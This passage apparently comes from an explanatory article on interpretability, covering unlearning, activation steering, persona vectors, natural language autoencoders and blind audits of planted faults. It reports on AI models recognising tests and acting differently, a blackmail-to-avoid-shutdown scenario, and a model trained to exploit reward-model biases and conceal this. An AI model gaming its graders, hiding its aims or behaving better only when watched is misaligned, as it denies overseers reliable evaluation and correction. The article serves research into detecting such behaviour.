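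Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, had more success by targeting the step in which the model looks up a fact. Causal tracing finds parts that affect the answer, which can include later parts that only put the retrieved fact into words. Guo and colleagues trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLP blocks in those layers to make the model give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

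The advantage showed when the researchers asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format, where edits to the lookup layers held up far better than edits to parts chosen by causal tracing or fine-tuning of the whole model. They also retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes, to see whether knowledge of the other half would return. About 20 per cent of it returned after edits to the lookup layers, compared with as much as 63 per cent after edits guided by causal tracing.

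This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help people change it, but the benefit was uneven. For example, when Guo and colleagues changed which sport the model associated with every basketball player, most methods did about equally well. Sports are also an easy case, because a probe has to distinguish only three answers. For more varied facts, the researchers needed a longer manual analysis to find the lookup step.

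### Steering with a direction

Steering leaves the weights alone. At a chosen layer, researchers replace the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour. Most methods add the same amount at every token they steer.

The simplest way to get $v$ is from contrasting prompts. Researchers collect activations from examples that show a behaviour and from examples that do not, then subtract one average from the other:

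$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^{-}$$

If flattering answers had an average activation of (3, 1) and frank ones (1, 1), $v$ would be (2, 0). Adding half of $v$ to a frank answer's activation of (1, 1) would give (2, 1), midway between the two averages.

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder, taking $v$ to be the direction of one entry in its dictionary. They have to choose the right entry, but they don't need to write contrasting examples. They can also train $v$ directly, adjusting it until the steered model is likely to produce a set of example responses. Shone and Dunlap took their steering vectors from single neurons. Natural language autoencoders let researchers edit a text description of an activation and convert the edited text back into an activation.

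Overlapping features make side effects likely. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, that if superposition holds, changing one feature may change others, and that several interventions at once may strengthen or cancel each other. In the earlier toy case of three features spaced round a circle, for example, the activation is (−1, 1.74) when only feature B is present, at strength 2. Adding A's direction, (1, 0), at strength 2 gives (1, 1.74). The reading for A is now 1, half the strength added, and the reading for B has fallen from 2 to about 1 as a side effect.

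### How steering compares with a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of whether steering beats simpler methods. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any one of them is 0, so an answer that only repeats "bridge" scores 0 even though it includes the concept.

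The detection test asked whether a passage contained the concept. Its scale runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that adjusts activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
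| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Direction from a probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest on steering by a wide margin, and the sparse autoencoder did badly at both detection and steering. The results also show that finding a direction that tracks a concept is not enough to control it. Probe directions were among the best for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing it. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose autoencoder features, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

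Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered an explanation. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, while others mainly change the output, and few do both strongly. One early-layer feature was active on the word "primary". Turning it up had no effect at low strength, and at high strength it made the model write "school school school", as though it were continuing from "primary". Turning up a later-layer feature for "hair", which had an output score of 0.81, produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

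Arad and colleagues looked for useful features by strongly activating each one on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checking whether the words linked to it became more likely. This takes one run of the model per feature. They then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model, using only the features that passed.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
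| Sparse autoencoder, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, original AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the gain as nearly threefold, but much of it came before any filtering. At layer 31, the rerun alone raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and the filter added only 0.083. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rerun's increase. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the check, while the prompting scores cover every concept. The filter probably helps, but even with it the autoencoder scored only about half as high as prompting.

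Other replies changed how researchers choose or label features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with matching tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With tags from several forums, steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA. But prompting stayed ahead, and it also scored higher with these simpler labels, so some of steering's gain came from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled" damage to a model, more useful for checking a feature's label than for running a product. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer.

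*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) introduced the first method covered here that outperformed prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt. They found that the prompt changes the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. To imitate the prompt's effect, they trained a direction for every layer and a small function that sets the steering strength from each activation. The best version scored 1.120 against prompting's 1.075 on the larger Gemma model, and 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller one, where the answers also became noticeably less relevant.

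On a test of formatting instructions, the same approach did not consistently beat prompting. The larger Gemma model followed 85.7 per cent of the instructions with prompting and 71.9 per cent with the best steering method. Using both raised this to 93.1 per cent, with almost no loss of coherence. Prompting is therefore the better starting point where a prompt can be written, and adding steering may help. Some jobs do not suit a prompt at all, such as making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it is being tested.

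### Predicting which feature will steer

Arad and colleagues judge a feature by turning it up and watching the output. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, May 2026) shows that researchers can also learn something from a feature's connections. It begins with two features active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to text about green, and both directly promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other does nothing.

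The two features have different effects because they feed different later features. Goel and colleagues rank these connections by their weights and by how often the connected features are active together. The feature that changed the answer feeds others that name colours, including one for saying "green". The other mostly feeds features for writing colours as computer codes, which suggested that it would matter for a question about those codes. When the researchers asked for green's hex code and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

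They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 information about the features in ten groups and asked it to rank the features by how likely each was to steer the model. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
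| Those passages and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, Opus did barely better than chance. Knowing the connections helped more than anything else in the table, but the final score is still closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. Ten groups is also a very small sample, and Anthropic presents the post as preliminary.

Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation while studying a test in which a model could resort to blackmail. Only one of them fed into features about acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that changed what the model did. This is a clear case of knowledge about a mechanism helping people choose an intervention. Such knowledge could save an auditor time when many features have plausible labels.

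### What steering costs

A steering vector can change a behaviour just by disturbing the model, so researchers need to check that the vector's direction matters. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) checked this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj built each direction from contrasting examples and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points.

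Raj then replaced the vectors with three kinds of control: random directions of the same size, directions derived from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random directions that disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. All the controls had an average effect close to zero, so the direction matters, though he notes that this does not show it is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

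Steering along a direction can change a model's behaviour as intended without acting in the way the model normally would. Heyman and Vandeputte made a model more sycophantic with ordinary steering at one layer, then compared its activations with those that a prompt for sycophancy produces. Just after the steering, the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. Later layers brought them closer again.

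Stronger steering usually makes a model worse in other ways. In AxBench, models followed instructions less well as researchers increased the strength of any steering method. For each model, behaviour and direction of change, Raj therefore chose the strength that had the most effect without lowering accuracy by more than a set amount on any of three general tests. He then checked the chosen settings on new questions.

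| Permitted loss of accuracy | Settings with any usable strength (of 56) | Settings that passed on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

With the strictest limit, most settings allowed no steering, and most of the rest failed the second check. Raj's method counts a setting as harmful unless the data make a loss above the limit unlikely, so some of those failures may be due to too few questions. But the general tests also missed some damage. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on maths problems fell by about 10 points on average, although he used only 64 problems and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 settings. *CANS* (2026) also reports that existing steering methods can improve the target behaviour while greatly reducing general ability.

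Success on multiple-choice questions was a poor guide to how steering affected free-form answers. A language model rated how strongly these answers showed each behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as intended, scoring 2.29 without steering, 1.35 when Raj steered against it and 2.77 when he steered towards it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Some steered answers from one Llama model never ended, so he excluded them.

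The best layer to steer also varies between models. In Raj's study, steering worked best around a third to a half of the way through the layers of the three older models, and about two-thirds of the way through those of Qwen2.5. An engineer can't safely copy the layer and steering strength from one model to another, and has to test the result on the kind of text her users will see.

### Persona vectors

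Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to steer a model's character. A developer describes a trait, such as sycophancy, and a language model writes some instructions that encourage it and others that discourage it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The persona vector is the difference between the target model's average activations under the two sets of instructions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents these vectors as a way to monitor and control traits without retraining the model.

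A developer can monitor a trait by measuring how far activations lie along its vector. AxBench gives some reason to expect this to work, since the difference between averages was the best detector in its tests, although the concepts tested were mostly topics and words rather than character traits. The same measurement can help developers screen training data before fine-tuning, by finding example answers that lie unusually far towards sycophancy so they can remove or inspect them.

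The basic vectors are much weaker than a prompt at controlling a trait. Heyman and Vandeputte scored how strongly each method could bring out three traits, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the answers were equally coherent.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Steering trained to imitate a prompt, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
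| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Developers more often want to prevent a trait, such as sycophancy, especially one that a model might pick up during fine-tuning. In preventative steering, they add the vector for the unwanted trait during training and remove it before anyone uses the model. If the vector already supplies the sycophancy in the training examples, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

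In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning three models on data designed to teach sycophancy or hallucination. The original models showed these traits at levels of 4 to 34 per cent, and fine-tuning without steering raised them to between 89 and 100 per cent. With preventative steering at the greatest strength they tried, the levels were as follows.

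| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

The method reduced both traits in every model, but usually left them far above their starting levels. Tang and colleagues stopped at a strength of 3, while *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the original work as using strengths of up to 5, so a higher strength might have reduced the traits further. The method did little harm to general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed, and the answers stayed coherent.

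Subtracting the vector while the model ran looked more effective, cutting both traits below 6 per cent, but coherence fell to 40 per cent in one case. Tang and colleagues applied this method to the original models, which had never learned the traits from the bad data, so the results cannot be compared with those for preventative steering.

The effects on safety were harder to predict. Adding the hallucination vector during training changed how often the models refused harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that succeeded was 39 to 85 percentage points lower than after the same training without steering. Most of that drop came at steering strengths where the hallucination rate was still above 96 per cent. The vector may overlap with whatever controls refusals, or it may have counteracted other damage from the training data.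 With sycophancy, the changes in safety were smaller, and every model improved on at least one safety test while getting worse on another.

In this case the side effect mostly made the models safer, but a developer who had checked only the trait, coherence and MMLU would have missed it. Each result also comes from a single training run. Tang and colleagues did not compare preventative steering with simpler remedies, such as inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the unwanted trait in the training prompts and leave that request out after training.

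## Translating internal activity into text

Analysts have to label features and spend hours reading attribution graphs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is meant to spare them that work by turning one activation into a few short passages of English. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes NLAs for three Claude models. Anthropic already uses NLAs to diagnose faults in Claude models before release, and they have helped auditing agents find a planted fault. However, the training does not require the passages to be true, even though they read like an account of what a model is thinking.

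### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA is a pair of models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes an explanation of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone.

1. Researchers run the original model on some text and record an activation $h$ at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. They rescale it to length 1.
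2. They give the verbaliser a prompt that asks for a description of a vector, and insert $h$ where the numbers for one token would normally go. The verbaliser writes four or five snippets of text.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the snippets and produces a rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$.
4. The squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ tells both models how well they did.

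Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the descriptions. Claude was given only the passages, so its descriptions are guesses based on the text.

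The next stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation and receives more reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor continues to train on the same explanations. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its earlier style. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction had improved.

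Researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{E\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15 (invented numbers), the FVE would be 0.7. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The missing part may still contain what an investigator needs.

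### Why a false explanation can score well

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify which activation it is rebuilding, not information about what that activation does. In their example, an explanation links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The link to those words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction. Changing the activation and watching the model's behaviour could expose the false claim, but the score might not.

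*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test of this problem on Qwen2.5-7B, in which researchers asked Claude to fill the warm-start descriptions with false statements. After reinforcement learning, the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, even though 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. An NLA trained normally reached 0.70. One likely reason for the small difference is that Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly, even when it made up the rest. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, reached 0.67.

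Training removed useless text. When the researchers ended every warm-start description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the verbaliser dropped the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Because it never varied, the sentence took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and when it does, training doesn't push the verbaliser to drop it.

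Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from a released Qwen NLA. About 2 per cent of the changes made reconstruction detectably worse. The true share is probably higher, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording that was of little use to a separately trained reconstructor.

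Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But these changes leave false claims in the text, so the check could miss the kind of code Dingeto found.

### How much of the text is true?

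The Claude NLAs passed several tests of whether their explanations contained information researchers had reason to expect in an activation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only a little. On one set of classification questions, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests. The results show that training worked, but not that an NLA is more informative than the transcript.

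Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to exclude information that a model could easily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. This suggests that the NLA extracted information from Qwen's activations that Qwen could not readily report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so anyone with access to a stronger model might not need the NLA.

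NLAs also confabulate, producing false statements that appear to come from the model's internal activity. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* puts the accuracy of that NLA's claims at 64 per cent for themes, 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for themes and repeated claims in the explanations, and use another method to check anything important.

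That advice is sensible, but it rests on claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Claims about a model's reasoning can't be checked the same way, because nobody has a similar record of that reasoning. A theme such as "the model intends to deceive" could recur across many tokens because the verbaliser makes the same mistake each time.

Independent tests of the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models gave worse results. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check each claim in an explanation against the source text. In a separate test, a language model was given only the explanation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

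| Model under study | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can therefore be full of unsupported claims and still identify a text. When one source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a Qwen NLA produced three other names. A reader could tell that the text was about someone's real name, but would get the name wrong. Some unsupported claims may be true, since a model can infer things that the source doesn't confirm.

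Researchers disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of plausible claims from the normally trained NLA fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent. Differences in models and judges could explain the disagreement, but an engineer using a small open model should not expect its NLA to be as accurate as the Claude NLAs.

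Changes to training can limit confabulation. Lek and colleagues built Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove noise from a blurred activation. This limited the growth of confabulation and kept much of the useful information. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims during a short final stage of training, which made the checkable claims more accurate. When they applied such a reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps, but some later fell while reconstruction was still improving, so FVE is a poor guide to when to stop training.

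### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

Researchers can test an explanation by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time using Opus 4.6. The NLA's explanation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two rebuilt activations as a steering vector and added it only at the newline token. With strong enough steering, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The edit worked as intended about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Some other lines were odd, such as one ending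 "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment used an edit that did not name the desired answer. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus usually gave an even one. The researchers changed the reward for even numbers in the explanation to a penalty, and the resulting vector produced more odd answers than a random vector did. Small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

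Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link between an activation and the model's choice, but point out that the activation could hold a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. An engineer can change the answer without determining which it holds, but this isn't enough for an investigator who wants to know the model's motive.

### Does Claude recognise a test?

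Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did not, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. But an NLA explanation of its internal activity included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

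To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then checked each explanation for signs of evaluation awareness, and they flagged a transcript if at least one explanation was positive. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 per cent of them.

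No record exists of what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect its belief and checked whether the readings changed too.

- **Tests and real use.** They compared seven alignment tests and nine capability tests with ordinary conversations and coding sessions.
- **Steering.** They built vectors from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a similar prompt without that statement. On all six tests they tried, steering towards awareness raised the reading and steering away lowered it.
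- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite prompts from eleven tests to look more like real use. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. No reading rose, though several of the falls were small enough to be chance.

In the first comparison, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 per cent), and both were conversations about designing tests. Readings were above 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those Opus's output never expressed suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports readings of 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, and under 1 per cent for real conversations on claude.ai.

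Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these figures are not calibrated, so a reading of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 20 per cent of the time. The figures also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each token independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of a positive explanation, sampling 50 tokens would flag 22 per cent of transcripts and sampling 200 would flag 63 per cent. Sampling can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected Opus's suspicion less often than Opus stated it, because the randomly sampled tokens usually fell outside the short passage where Opus did so. Even explanations of tokens next to that passage showed no awareness.

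Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that represents only that a prompt looks artificial, or is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the same changes. This is a serious objection to the comparison with real use and to the rewritten prompts. It applies less to the steering vectors, which came from an explicit statement about testing, but they show only that the NLA can detect the idea of a test when someone adds it. Either interpretation gives developers reason to worry that the model distinguishes tests from real use. The study does not establish that an NLA is the best way to detect this, since the researchers accept that probes or asking the model directly might also work.

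### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An NLA describes whatever its training has made it likely to mention. An activation oracle instead answers a question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations and questions whose answers they already know. An investigator can use an oracle to ask directly about a suspected fault, but the question can also prompt a plausible guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording the questions shifted scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers say their simple training recipe probably made both problems worse.

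Specialised training can also make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models trained to keep a word secret. A general oracle could recover the word from their activations, but oracles trained further on those same models could lose that ability. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA on similar models. They applied it to the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

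The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, does not need a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in 2026. Researchers measure how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

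Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the usual last step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Because the J-lens applies one fixed calculation, it can't produce a made-up explanation as a verbaliser can. But it produces only a list of words, and the analyst has to work out how they are related. The basic version covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A refinement called the R-lens calculates the effects on later layers differently. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built the J++ lens by combining the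 R-lens with a method that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

The J-lens also adds to the evidence on evaluation awareness. In some alignment tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding directions could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. This is stronger evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and its behaviour changed.

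### Does the text show why a model acted?

A description of an activation may be accurate without explaining how the model used it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model follows. A useful explanation should at least help someone predict what would happen if the input changed.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLAs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders helped with such predictions. The researchers began with unexpected behaviour in ordinary prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code had parameters called "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the highest value. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

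Claude Opus 4.8 then read transcripts of many such cases and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It could also call one of the three tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models studied, and the result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. The result is notable partly because several of the researchers had helped develop NLAs. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

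In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood found a similar gap in two small open models. Sood asked them survey questions with and without social pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. Sood then used a simple classifier to identify three things from the words of the NLA explanations, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

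| What the classifier had to identify | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 0.98 or higher |
| The option the pressure favoured (where measurable) | 0.81–0.92 |
| Whether the pressure had changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

Scores for the last question were much higher on another dataset, but it had only 32 distinct claims, so repeated wording may have helped. A probe trained on the same activations did better than the explanations, so at least some of the missing information was available to the verbaliser. Sood then added to each explanation a correct sentence about whether the pressure had worked. The reconstructor did no better with this sentence than with one that said the opposite, so training may not have rewarded the verbaliser for including this information.

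Better reconstruction may not solve this problem. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce a model's behaviour more accurately. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, neither longer training nor changes to the method improved an NLA's ability to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. An investigator can use an explanation to decide which possible cause to test first, but still has to change the prompt or the activation to test it.

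### Choosing which tokens to read

NLAs also take too much compute to use on everything a model writes. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. Training also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours.

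Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens and described the average, which reduced the number of explanations. When Qwen made up the result of a failed search, averaging over more tokens made the fabrication easier to detect, until the average included tokens outside the made-up passage. Averaging made secret words harder to recover, because the clearest sign was at the start of the model's response and averaging it with the surrounding tokens weakened it.

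An investigator who reads only the tokens that look important may also miss the cause. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* found that tokens in the question and filler tokens carried more of an intervention's effect than the meaningful words in the response.

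## Blind audits of models with planted faults

Most of the tests described so far began with a behaviour that researchers had already noticed. But an auditor may know only that something could be wrong with a model. Researchers recreate this situation in blind audits. One group trains a model, called a model organism, to have a particular fault, and a second group looks for the fault without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows what the fault is, it can check whether auditors who see the model's internals find it more often, or sooner, than auditors who don't.

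### A model that plays to its grader

Developers usually train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings and scores each answer. A chatbot with information about the reward model's mistakes could exploit them to get higher scores. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model deliberately trained to do this. Researchers made up 52 biases for reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even for omelettes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same kind of model, mention a more harmful bias, giving lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor.

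The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on fabricated documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed all 52 biases. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of them, holding out five as a check, and it exploited those five as well. The only thing connecting these behaviours was the model's belief that reward models scored them highly, so this is good evidence that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted what it was doing, so the researchers also trained it not to admit it. An open-source replication by Anthropic has 51 biases, again with five held out.

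### Four human teams

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team could not see the data. After the teams had done some open-ended investigation, the organisers told each of them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of anything else the model did for the same reason.

The three teams with access to the training data gave a correct answer, and the team without it failed. The teams chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy) and wrote the first words of its answers. Supplying the first words sometimes led the model to reveal that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. Teams made their breakthrough when they found the fabricated documents, which were a tiny part of the training data. They could then read the list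 of biases or ask the model for everything it had learned about those biases.

One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The team gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One of them was most active on text about reward-model biases. Anthropic's researchers were astonished, because the team seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. They then tried semantic search, a simpler method that ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. With the same sentence as the query, it found the documents just as well as the SAE.

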